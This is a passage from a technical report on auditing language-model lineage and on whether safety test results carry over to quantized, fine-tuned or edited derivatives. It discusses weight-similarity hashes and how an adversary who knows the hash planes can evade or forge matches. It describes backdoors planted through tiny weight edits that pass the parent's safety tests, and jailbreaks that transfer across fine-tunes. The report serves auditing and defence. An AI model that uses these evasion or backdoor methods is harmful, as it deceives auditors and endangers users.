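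Models can also form a chain, in which each is the parent of the next. Li and colleagues made five such chains by fine-tuning each of five base models on three datasets in turn. The software was told which model was the base. It used each of the three later checkpoints as the anchor, compared the direction from the anchor to the base with the directions from the anchor to the other two checkpoints, and averaged the two overlaps. If the three training steps make equally large changes in unrelated directions, the average should be 0 for the first checkpoint, 0.35 for the second and 0.70 for the third. The measured averages rose in the right order in all five chains. Real chains may be harder to order, since a developer can branch off or merge models at any step.

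### What edits do to the direction

Witness Overlap subtracts one model's weights from another's, so the weights have to line up. If the neurons have been reordered, the auditor must first reverse this, for example with the alignment methods described earlier. The models also have to come from the same family, although the software still found the base in all 22 trials where one unrelated model was added to a family of 11.

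Editing only the child often makes it easier to tell which model came first. When Li and colleagues quantized only the child to 8 bits, accuracy with one witness rose from 94.0% to 99.25%. The rounding errors move the child further from both the parent and the witness, which makes the parent look more central. Adding random noise to the child's weights had the same effect.

Pruning every child model can reverse the inferred order of parent and child. Li and colleagues removed the smallest weights from all the GPT-2 derivatives but left the base model intact.

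| Weights removed from every derivative | Cosine version | SVD version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| 10% | 53.3% | 77.8% |
| 30% | 17.8% | 41.1% |

At 30%, both versions did worse than a coin flip. The derivatives have nearly the same small weights, so pruning probably removed many of the same ones from each. This would give all the derivatives a large shared change and push ρ above λ/2. The same might happen if an auditor compared several quantized derivatives with an unquantized base. Li and colleagues quantized either all the models in a family or only one child, so they did not test that case.

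### Starting values that survive training

Some weights still hold the random values they had before training began, and these can identify the training run a model came from without anyone's testimony. For example, training may barely change the embedding row for a token that never appears in the training text, such as one reserved for future use.

A generator computes the starting values from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence, so the values are not truly random. A graphics chip splits the job among many parallel workers, so where each number lands depends on how many workers there are. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81.

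The number of workers depends on the number of processor cores. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, NVIDIA's Hopper chips have 132 cores, and the newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Surviving rows can therefore reveal both the seed and the type of chip that produced the starting values.

In November 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue used this method to investigate whether Chinese developers had access to Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. His Unemployment Labs report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, found matching patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

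The clearest result is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DePue ran the standard software on a physical Blackwell B300 chip and reproduced 445 of 469 chosen rows bit for bit. According to the Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, another 16 rows were highly correlated with the originals, and training had partly changed the other 8. An older H100 chip reproduced none of these rows, but it did reproduce all 57,344 surviving values examined in DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 could not. Changing the seed by one broke the matches.

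DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best chance match among them would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. DePue also tested the recovered settings on weights that the search had not used. For 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method's results matched the disclosure every time.

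AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same layout if only 148 or 152 of its 304 units are active. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by using small differences in how AMD's and NVIDIA's chips do arithmetic. Of 377 surviving values for which the chips give different results, 363 matched NVIDIA's and none matched AMD's. For the other five models, AMD remains possible but unlikely, since the developer would have had to set up its chips in this unusual way.

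An auditor can use the same evidence to trace lineage. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and Kasanmascheff describes it as K3 with further training. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code started on Hopper chips, but a small part matches Blackwell, so Moonshot probably created that part separately and added it to the older weights.

A shared seed alone doesn't show that two models share weights. DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even though the initial values that survived training came from different types of chip. Developers often reuse a seed, so an auditor should compare the surviving values. Even identical values show only that two models started from the same initial weights.

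In principle, starting values that survive training can also show which model came first. Further training can overwrite a starting value but will almost certainly not restore it exactly. If a row still has its starting values in model A but not in model B, then A does not descend from B, unless somebody copied the row back. B may descend from A, or both may descend from a common parent.

The method identifies the chip that created the model's starting values, but the developer may have trained the model on other hardware. The weights also do not show where the chips were or who owned them. The method works only if a recognizable pattern has survived, and DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but that by mid-November no outside group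 had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

A developer can remove this evidence by writing new random numbers into the rows for unused tokens, which has almost no effect on the model's behaviour. Somebody could also copy those rows from another model to suggest a false connection. An auditor should look for surviving values in several parts of a model, and should not treat their absence as evidence either way.

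## What a matching signature does and does not guarantee

Researchers often call the code from a similarity hash a signature, though it is unrelated to digital signatures. In a test record, a 256-bit SimHash code looks just like a SHA-256 hash, but a SimHash match supports a much weaker conclusion than a SHA-256 match.

Two SimHash codes differ at each bit with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. All the randomness is in the choice of planes, and the formula assumes that the weights are fixed first and that the software then draws the planes independently of them. Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* that guarantees of this kind cover only an adversary who must choose both inputs before knowing anything about the hash function.

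A cryptographic hash has to withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs after learning how the function works. The design of SHA-256 is public, but even an attacker who studies it for years cannot feasibly find two files with the same hash. Qu and colleagues describe collisions in a locality-sensitive hash, by contrast, as intentional.

SimHash's guarantee is a theorem, so it holds however much computing power an attacker has. SHA-256's guarantee is unproven, but cryptographers trust it because many people have tried and failed to break the function.

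Honest developers meet SimHash's condition even if the planes are public, because they don't use the planes to train their models. Suppose a registry holds 3 million unrelated models and counts two codes as a match if they differ in at most 64 of 256 bits. There are about 4.5 trillion pairs, but the chance that at least one pair matches by accident is below 0.5%. This calculation doesn't apply if somebody has chosen weights based on the planes.

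### Small edits that leave the code unchanged

A similarity hash is useful because fine-tuning and quantization hardly change its codes. For the same reason, it can miss a harmful edit that changes the weights by the same amount or less.

Suppose an edit adds a vector that is perpendicular to the weights and ε times as long. The angle between the old and new weights is then almost exactly ε, in radians. For a 256-bit code:

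average number of bits that change = 256 × θ/π

chance that the code stays the same = (1 − θ/π)²⁵⁶

*ZK-Value* (2026), which uses SimHash to estimate the value of training data, gives the second formula for codes of any length. If ε is 0.01, 0.8 bits change on average, and the code stays the same about 44% of the time. Both figures are averages over random draws of the planes. Once a registry has drawn its planes, whether a particular edit changes the code is fixed.

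An edit can also replace a small fraction f of the parameters with unrelated values of the same typical size, which lowers the cosine similarity to 1 − f. One of the backdoor attacks described earlier changed 0.02% of the parameters. For that fraction, the angle is 0.02 radians and about 1.6 bits of the signature change.

The table compares one code for the whole model with a separate code for each tensor, assuming 300 tensors of equal size and an edit confined to one of them.

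| Edit | Whole-model code: bits changed | Whole-model code: chance of no change | Tensor's own code: bits changed | Tensor's own code: chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of 0.1% of the weights' length | 0.08 | 92% | 1.4 | 24% |
| Change of 1% of the weights' length | 0.8 | 44% | 14 | below 1 in a million |
| 0.02% of parameters replaced | 1.6 | 19% | 28 | below 1 in a trillion |

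Separate codes for each tensor make small changes easier to detect because each tensor has a much smaller norm than the whole model. With 300 tensors of equal norm, a small change confined to one of them is √300, or about 17, times as large relative to that tensor as to the model. The auditor also learns which tensor changed.

If the edit is spread evenly over all the tensors, each one changes by the same proportion as the whole model. A 1% change then flips about 0.8 bits in each code on average. With 300 codes, the chance that all of them stay the same is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The improvement comes from having 76,800 bits instead of 256, so a single 76,800-bit code for the whole model would detect this kind of edit just as well.

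Neither a longer code nor separate codes can show whether a change is harmful. Quantization to 4 bits typically flips around 8 of the 256 bits, ten times as many as a deliberate edit of 1%. An auditor who ranked models by the number of changed bits would therefore treat the harmless quantized copy as more suspicious than the edited one. An auditor who only needs to know whether a tensor has changed should use SHA-256, which is also 32 bytes and detects every edit.

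SimHash also ignores a vector's length. Multiplying every weight in a tensor by 2 leaves the vector on the same side of every plane, so the tensor's code does not change. Storing each vector's length next to its code makes such scaling detectable and adds almost no overhead.

An identical code limits how far apart two models can be, provided nobody chose the weights to fit the planes. If the angle between the models were 2.1° or more, all 256 bits would agree at most 5% of the time, so the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the angle is smaller. That still allows for a perpendicular change of up to 3.7% of the weights' length. Many real fine-tuning runs don't change the weights by much more than this. The one that produced Alpaca, for example, changed LLaMA-7B's weights by about 4.5% of their length, which would flip only about 4 bits.

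### From close weights to close outputs

A small change in the weights provably causes only a limited change in the output, but for deep networks the provable limit is too loose to be useful. We can see why in a simple network where each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and every layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero.

Let s be a matrix's largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose somebody adds a change Δ to each matrix, and Δ can stretch a vector by a factor of at most δs. For example, if δ is 0.01, the change can stretch a vector at most 1% as much as the matrix can.

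Write h for the vector that enters a layer in the original network and h′ for the one that enters it in the edited network. Before the layer removes negative values, its two outputs differ by:

(W + Δ)h′ − Wh = (W + Δ)(h′ − h) + Δh

The first term is the error from earlier layers, which this layer can stretch by up to s(1 + δ). The second is the new error that this layer adds, which is at most δs times the length of h. Replacing negative values with zero never moves two vectors further apart, so:

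new error ≤ s(1 + δ) × old error + δs × length of h

The tiny two-unit network from earlier has s = 3.19 in its first layer and s = 1.41 in its second. With the input (1, 1), whose length is 1.41, the output is 1. If δ is 0.01, the error after the first layer is at most 0.01 × 3.19 × 1.41 = 0.045. The second layer can increase this to 0.064 and add up to 0.064 of its own, so the final error is at most 0.13. Making every weight 1% larger raises the output to 1.02, an error of 0.02, so the bound is correct but already more than six times too large for this edit.

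Applying the same step to L layers with the same s gives:

final error ≤ s^L × ((1 + δ)^L − 1) × length of the input

The table shows this bound for an input of length 1 and δ = 0.01.

| Layers | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 2.1 | 21 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 160,000 | 1.6 billion |

The bound grows so fast because it assumes the worst case at every layer, where the error points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Accidental errors rarely do this, but the bound also has to cover edits designed to do it.

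Similarity codes weaken the guarantee further, because SimHash depends on the length of the change as one long vector, whereas the bound depends on how far the change can stretch another vector. For example, a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 independent random weights with standard deviation σ has length 4,096σ but stretches vectors by at most about 128σ. A change with 1% of the matrix's length has length 41σ. If all of it acts in a single direction, it can stretch a vector by 41σ, so δ is 0.32 instead of 0.01. With 32 layers, even the most favourable column of the table then rises from 0.37 to about 7,200. This is a realistic concern because LoRA adapters are designed to concentrate their changes in a few directions.

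A proof for a Transformer would be more complicated, because attention multiplies hidden values by one another and other parts rescale them or carry them past a layer. Even a tight bound on the change in output would not guarantee the same reply. A language model scores every possible next token. If the first token of a refusal scores only 0.01 higher than the first token of an answer, a change of 0.02 can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply depends on that token. So the auditor has to run the model to measure how an edit affects its behaviour.

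### Public planes and secret planes

So far, we have assumed that edits are made without regard to the planes. Somebody who knows the planes can choose weights to get the code they want, and the θ/π formula then gives no protection. They might hide a copy by making its code differ from the original's, or make an untested model appear to match a tested one. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates*, call the first an evasion attack and the second a collision attack.

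Similarity hashes for pictures have already had this problem. Apple planned to use one, NeuralHash, to find known child abuse images. According to *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*, by Holmgren, Liu and colleagues, Apple abandoned the plan partly because people found completely different pictures that the system treated as similar.

A registry can keep its planes secret. Anyone who knows nothing about the planes has to choose weights independently of them, as the theorem requires. But developers can then no longer compute their own codes. They have to give their weights to the registry's operator, and outsiders have to trust the operator's results. If the planes leak, the operator has to choose new ones and rehash every model, which requires keeping the original weights or asking for them again.

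Secrecy also wears away with use, because every answer from the registry can reveal something about the planes. Boyle and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection according to what an adversary can use:

| Level | What the adversary can use |
|---|---|
| Non-robust | Nothing |
| Evaluation oracle | Answers about whether inputs match |
| Double oracle | Those answers and the codes themselves |
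| Direct access | The full description of the hash function |

A hash at the second level can provably move up to the third if the operator encrypts the codes and decrypts them only to compare them. Reaching the second level is harder. If a hash gives the wrong answer with only negligible probability, its answers reveal nothing the adversary could not have worked out alone. But a similarity hash has borderline cases, in which the answer depends on the planes.

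Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, proved that an adversary can exploit the search even if the hash functions stay hidden. By choosing each query based on earlier answers, the adversary can find one that the search wrongly fails on, exponentially faster than by trying queries at random. Their proof applies to a search method for strings of bits and assumes that one stored item is far from all the others. *On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching* (2025) shows that, when the strings are fairly short, extra copies of the search structure can protect against this attack. The number of copies grows with the square root of the number of queries. A registry can also limit how many queries each user makes and report only whether there is a match, not how close it is.

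Another option is to draw the planes after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer publishes a commitment, such as a SHA-256 hash of the weights. The auditor then draws new planes, and both the developer and the holder of the tested model compute codes with them. The planes can be public because nobody can change the weights any more. This works well for checking one suspected match between two parties who do not want to show each other their weights. It does not work for searching a large registry, because the operator would have to recompute the code of every stored model for each search. The auditor also needs some assurance that both parties computed their codes from the committed weights.

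Xu and Sheng sketch a cryptographic proof that would stop a developer from making up a code. The developer could still choose weights that produce a misleading one, and Xu and Sheng acknowledge that such codes do not inherently resist deliberate collisions.

None of these precautions helps detect small edits. Even when the planes are kept secret, a 1% change to the weights leaves a 256-bit code unchanged 44% of the time.

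### Hashes that stay reliable against an adversary

Cryptographers have tried to combine the two kinds of hash. Boyle and colleagues introduced the robust property-preserving hash, which has one algorithm for computing short codes and another for comparing them. The comparison tests a fixed property of the original inputs, such as whether they differ in at most t bits. The hash is robust if an efficient adversary who knows the full description of both algorithms has only a negligible probability of finding two inputs for which the comparison gives the wrong result. If the property is equality, an ordinary collision-resistant hash already meets this definition.

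Their first construction is for strings of bits. It picks many overlapping sets of positions, applies a collision-resistant hash to the bits in each set, and stores the results. This resembles hashing a model tensor by tensor, but the sets are chosen so that the number of mismatched hashes between two strings reflects how many bits differ. To make distant strings look close, an adversary would have to find collisions in the hash. The construction leaves a gap between "close" and "far" in which either answer is acceptable.

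Later constructions removed the gap. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Fleischhacker and Simkin, 2020) gave the first robust hash for an exact limit on the number of differing bits. Holmgren and colleagues made these hashes shorter using error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message. In their construction, each input gets a short checksum and a collision-resistant hash. Subtracting one input's checksum from the other's gives the checksum of the difference between the inputs, and the same holds for the hashes. If only a few bits differ, a decoder can turn the checksum of the difference into a short list of possible differences, and the hashes can be used to check whether any of them is correct.

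These methods do not suit model weights, because fine-tuning changes too many bits. Holmgren and colleagues prove that a hash for inputs of n bits and an exact limit of t differing bits needs a code of about H(t/n) × n bits, even without any adversary, where:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model with 8 billion two-byte weights has 128 billion bits. Wang and colleagues recognized model families using a limit of 4 differing bits per weight, which makes t/n 0.25 and H 0.81. The code would then take up about 13 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the model itself. Even a limit of 1 bit per weight would require 5.4 gigabytes. Allowing a gap avoids this minimum size, but the constructions by Boyle and colleagues shrink the input only by a constant factor, and the share of differing bits they tolerate falls towards zero as inputs get longer.

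Counting differing bits is also a poor way to measure how much weights have changed. In BF16, flipping the most significant exponent bit turns 0.0234 into about 8 × 10³⁶, but this counts the same as flipping the least significant bit.

Asghar and colleagues built an image hash for a distance that adds up the sizes of the changes. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the hash was about a fifth as long as the image when the distance limit was equivalent to an average change of 0.1 per value, on a scale from 0 to 255. They prove that the hash is robust against evasion but not against collisions, so it would not stop somebody from passing off an untested model as a tested one.

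*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what an auditor needs. Its hash preserves straight-line distance. Like SimHash, it multiplies the input by a public random matrix, but it rounds the results to a grid instead of keeping only their signs. Any such matrix with fewer outputs than inputs sends some non-zero vectors to zero, so no guarantee can cover all real-valued inputs. The hash therefore accepts only inputs whose entries are whole numbers from 0 to B. Misleading inputs still exist, but the paper gives evidence that nobody can find them efficiently, partly by linking the task to well-studied problems in cryptography.

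The hash could in principle apply to quantized weights, which are whole numbers in a limited range, but its distortion is a problem. Distortion is the factor by which the ratio between hashed and true distances can vary. If the hash turns n numbers into m, the distortion is roughly B × n/m for large B. For 8-bit weights (B = 255) hashed to a tenth as many numbers, the distortion is about 2,550.

A guarantee that allows a distortion of 2,550 is far too imprecise for an auditor to distinguish a fine-tuned model from an unrelated one. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a tenth of their length, the unrelated model is only about 14 times as far from the original as the fine-tuned one is. The hash would usually do far better than its guarantee on models that nobody had tampered with, but so does SimHash, with much shorter codes.

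A better construction may eventually provide short, robust codes for weights. Such codes would prevent people from making distant models look close or close models look distant, but they could not detect a disguise that changes the distance itself, such as reordering the neurons. A model with a small harmful edit would also still look close to the original, because their weights are close.

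## Whether a safety test result carries over to a near match

Suppose an auditor has matched an insurance company's language model to a parent model that refused 95% of harmful requests in a safety test. The company has since changed its copy of the parent's weights, so the auditor has to decide how well the 95% figure predicts the refusal rate of the company's model.

### What a test record covers

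A test result describes one set of weights running inside one system. That system includes the system prompt (instructions given to the model before each conversation), the software and its settings, and any filters on inputs and outputs. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that restrictions trained into the weights are present in every copy, while restrictions in a provider's software apply only to that provider's service. If the original tests ran through an online service, some of the refusals may have come from a filter that a downloaded copy lacks.

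The result also depends on how the testers measured it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. The choice of judge matters too. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared replies from a model and its quantized copy. An AI judge found that harmful replies had increased by 6.2 percentage points, while the human estimate was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Much of the disagreement concerned replies cut off by a length limit just as the model was starting to comply.

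Finally, a safety test can cover only the attacks known at the time. A model that withstood every known attack in January may fail against one published in June, even though its weights have not changed.

### Quantized copies

Quantization can make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests without much loss of text quality. Developers often assume that it leaves safety alone, because it usually has little effect on ordinary tasks. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six models and several number formats. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original's or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A company that checked only quality would probably have approved all nine. The worst case was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a popular quantization method.

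Comparing weights would not have revealed the problem either. In every quantized model Kadadekar examined, the refusal direction, on which Xu and Sheng's fingerprint is based, had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original model's. A model can evidently stop refusing even when this direction barely changes.

Kaya tested whether the size of the weight change determines the effect. If W is an original matrix and E is the rounding error from 4-bit quantization, the quantized matrix is W + E. Kaya also built models with the error reversed (W − E), halved and doubled. Three more models had the entries of E shuffled within small groups, and another three had random noise of the same size. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training. The original model complied with 45.0%.

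| Change to the weights | Size relative to the weights | Change in compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the rounding error | 4.7% | −5.8 |
| Ordinary 4-bit quantization | 9.3% | −10.3 |
| The same error, reversed | 9.3% | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or random errors | 9.3% | −7.3 to +6.5, average −1.1 |
| GPTQ | 11.1% | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | 11.8% | −16.0 |
| Twice the rounding error | 18.6% | −17.8 |

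The models with a 9.3% change all have a cosine similarity of about 0.996 to the original, so we could not tell them apart by similarity score. But their changes in compliance ranged from −10.3 to +6.5 points. Making a given error larger steadily increased its effect, but differences in pattern between errors of the same size mattered more.

The quantized Llama complied less often, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), so it had not become safer. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often. When Kaya began the reply with a few compliant words, it went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

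The two studies got opposite results for the same model. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with jailbreak prompts 5 points less often. Kadadekar used direct requests and Kaya used disguised ones, and two GPTQ versions of a model can also have different weights. A test record that describes the version only as "4-bit GPTQ" is therefore too vague to reuse.

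The studies agree better on milder formats. No 8-bit version in Kaya's study had a significantly different rate after correction for multiple tests, and neither did the two models in Q4_K_M, a format common on home computers. Kadadekar found that Q4_K_M changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models, though one failed the wider set of checks. Even 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3–10% of individual prompts in Kaya's main test, about equally in each direction. An auditor can therefore expect an 8-bit copy to refuse about as often as the original, but not on exactly the same prompts.

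### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning has less predictable effects, because each developer trains on different data. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used 15 benchmarks to compare public models from Hugging Face with the official chat model of the same family. The safety score in the table is the average share of harmful requests that a model handled safely on five of those benchmarks. The weight change covers a single matrix in a middle layer.

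| Model | Purpose | Weight change | Change in safety score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Compared with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct* | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Raw model, before chat training | 18.3% | −17.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, trained on safety data | 18.3% | −14.2 |
| code-instruct | Programming | 18.3% | −3.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | 2.4% | +6.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software tools | 1.3% | −5.7 |
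| *Compared with Qwen3-1.7B* | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | 1.9% | −13.5 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Screening content | 1.3% | +0.5 |
| hh_harmful | Trained on harmful replies | 0.2% | −2.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software tools | 0.1% | +18.5 |

Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the smallest weight change in the table but the largest change in safety score. It handled many more harmful requests safely, but its rejection rate for harmless requests also rose by about 30 points. A developer's description of a model is no better than the size of the weight change for predicting how safety will change. Aegis-SFT-DPO scored far below the official chat model despite being trained on safety data, while the Qwen model trained on harmful replies lost only 2.7 points.

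Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct each differ from the chat model by 18.3%, exactly as much as the raw model does. The most likely explanation is that their developers started from the raw model, so neither had the chat model's safety training. An auditor who assumed they came from the chat model would make the mistake described earlier of crediting them with its refusal training.

Without these two and the raw model, nine small models remain, including three that are not in the table. Among these nine, the rank correlation between the size of the weight change and the loss of safety is only about 0.2. The sample is small, and the scores are so rough that differences of a few points mean little. In a check on models with an added safety patch, all three AI judges agreed on only 22% of replies. Measuring one layer can also miss the change. One jailbroken version of a larger Qwen model had an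 adapter only in layers 48 to 63, so layer 28, which Han and Takahashi measured, was unchanged.

Controlled experiments show that the amount of training is also a poor guide. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several harmless datasets, each time from the same starting point and for 250 steps. Training on the original questions and answers barely changed the harmfulness score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00. In other datasets, the questions were reworded so that the model was more likely to refuse them at first. Training it to answer those questions also made it more willing to answer harmful requests.

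Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always reduce safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety usually got worse in the first rounds of training and then recovered. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models gave about as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning, Qwen-3-4B gave fewer, and Llama-3.2-1B gave more.

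Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3-4B often replied to unsafe questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the replies before concluding that a derivative has lost its safety training.

One proposed explanation for these results is that a safety-trained model's weights sit in a "safe basin", a region where the model stays safe. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), fine-tuning can push the weights out of the basin when the best weights for the new task differ from the best weights for safety. This fits the table of rounding errors, where random changes had little effect on average but a specific one had a large effect. Under this explanation, distance from the parent is not enough to predict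 safety, because the basin may be wide in one direction and narrow in another.

There is less evidence on pruning and merging. Han and Takahashi tested one pruned and retrained version of Qwen3.5-27B, and its average score across safety, cybersecurity, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability fell by 6 points. They don't separate the effects of pruning and retraining. For a merged model, an auditor has test records for the parents but none for the average of their weights, and should treat the merged model as untested.

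### Backdoors in small changes

The studies above concern side effects, but a change designed to cause harm can be far smaller. The *BadEngram* attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu, mentioned earlier, put a backdoor into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing 0.019% of its parameters (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). All the changes were in the part of the model that looks up stored information, so the rest of the network stayed identical to the original.

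On two standard sets of harmful requests, the altered model complied with 47.8% and 64.0% when the secret trigger was present, but with 0.9% and 0.0% when it was absent. Repeating the parent's safety tests would therefore have produced nearly perfect scores. An auditor using tensor hashes would find the change only by comparing every one, because the main layers match completely.

Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery's researchers hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" one like it. A near match that passes the original model's tests may therefore be dangerous if nobody can explain why some of its weights differ. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights, so hashes cannot separate a planted change from the legitimate ones. The auditor then has to rely partly on who made the changes and what records they kept.

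### Tested parts in new combinations

Even an unchanged component can behave differently when a developer connects it to a new one. The best-studied case is a language model with an image encoder attached. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) cites several studies in which such models answered harmful requests that they would have refused as text alone, sometimes after only a blank or irrelevant picture was added.

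*MMAligner* (2026) tested four open models on unsafe requests, presented first as text and then as a combination of text and pictures. Adding pictures reduced the average refusal rate by 31.61%, and two of the models, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused fewer than 5% of the unsafe requests with pictures. The researchers also checked that the pictures had not simply made the requests harder to understand. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a test record based only on text would not have revealed the problem.

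The insurance company is in this situation, since nobody has tested the parts of its system together. The language model could not process photographs before, so the old records contain no tests of how it responds to a harmful request in a photograph.

An adapter's effect also depends on the model it is added to. Han and Takahashi used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to compute an adapter meant to restore refusals, then added it to eight related models. The adapter raised the combined score for safety, cybersecurity, harmless requests and general ability by 6.5 points in Aegis-SFT-DPO but lowered it by 2.0 points in code-instruct. A registry entry recording the first result would not have been enough to predict the second.

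Software settings can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. While a language model writes a reply, it keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in temporary storage called the KV cache, which operators can compress to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports what share of 320 harmful requests several models refused at different levels of compression.

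| Precision of the cache | DeepSeek-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 51.9% | 72.8% | 65.3% |
| 4 bits | 49.7% | 73.1% | 65.0% |
| 3 bits | 32.8% | 71.6% | 76.6% |
| 2 bits | 16.6% | 13.4% | 34.7% |

The weights are the same throughout each column, and so are the hashes. But at 3 bits, one model refused much less, one hardly changed and one refused more. A test result therefore carries over to a new system with a matching hash only if that system also resembles the one in the record.

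### Inherited behaviour and inherited flaws

Knowing a model's parent is still useful because many derivatives stay close to it, like the two larger models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour varies less within model families than between them, even across generations. But with so few generations, the differences were not statistically significant. Successive generations also often share a developer's safety methods without sharing weights, so the stability may come from the developer.

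Fixes can also carry over between related models. Han and Takahashi's adapter raised the safety score of the eight Llama models by 8.5 points on average, though it also raised their rejection rate for harmless requests by 2.1 points. An auditor who knows a model's family can look for a fix that worked on a related model, then test it on the model being audited.

Flaws often survive fine-tuning. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) developed jailbreak prompts on several public models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The prompts worked significantly better on fine-tuned versions of the model they were developed on than on fine-tuned versions of other models. Someone who identifies the public model from which a private product was fine-tuned can therefore prepare an attack without using the product.

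Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), fine-tuning compromised versions of Qwen2.5 on entirely clean data did not remove the backdoors. However, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier findings on fine-tuning as a defence and calls the evidence mixed.

These results suggest that a match is better evidence of an inherited flaw than of inherited safety. This also makes sense logically, because a safety result covers a wide range of prompts, and a change to the weights can invalidate it anywhere in that range. A flaw that one kind of prompt can trigger will remain unless the change affects how the model responds to that kind.

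*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), by Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, offers the most direct comparison. It tests two models against versions that other people had edited to stop refusing. The editor of the Qwen model changed 144 tensors and left the rest identical. The edited version no longer refused any question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but it still affirmed, in simplified and traditional Chinese and in English, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The edit had removed the protective behaviour but only weakened a bias that users presumably hoped to escape.

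This is only one pair of models, and the editor had aimed specifically at refusals, so refusals suffered most, as expected. None of these studies tracks both a parent's safety and its flaws through the same set of ordinary fine-tuning runs, which would be a fairer test. Some derivatives do lose flaws. For example, Qwen-3-4B gave many harmful answers before fine-tuning and fewer afterwards.

The stronger reason to treat flaws and safety differently is that wrongly assuming inherited safety can do more harm than wrongly suspecting an inherited flaw. An auditor who makes the first mistake may let the company release a dangerous product, while the second mistake only leads to one unnecessary test. A match should therefore be reason enough to look for the parent's known flaws, but not to skip a safety test.

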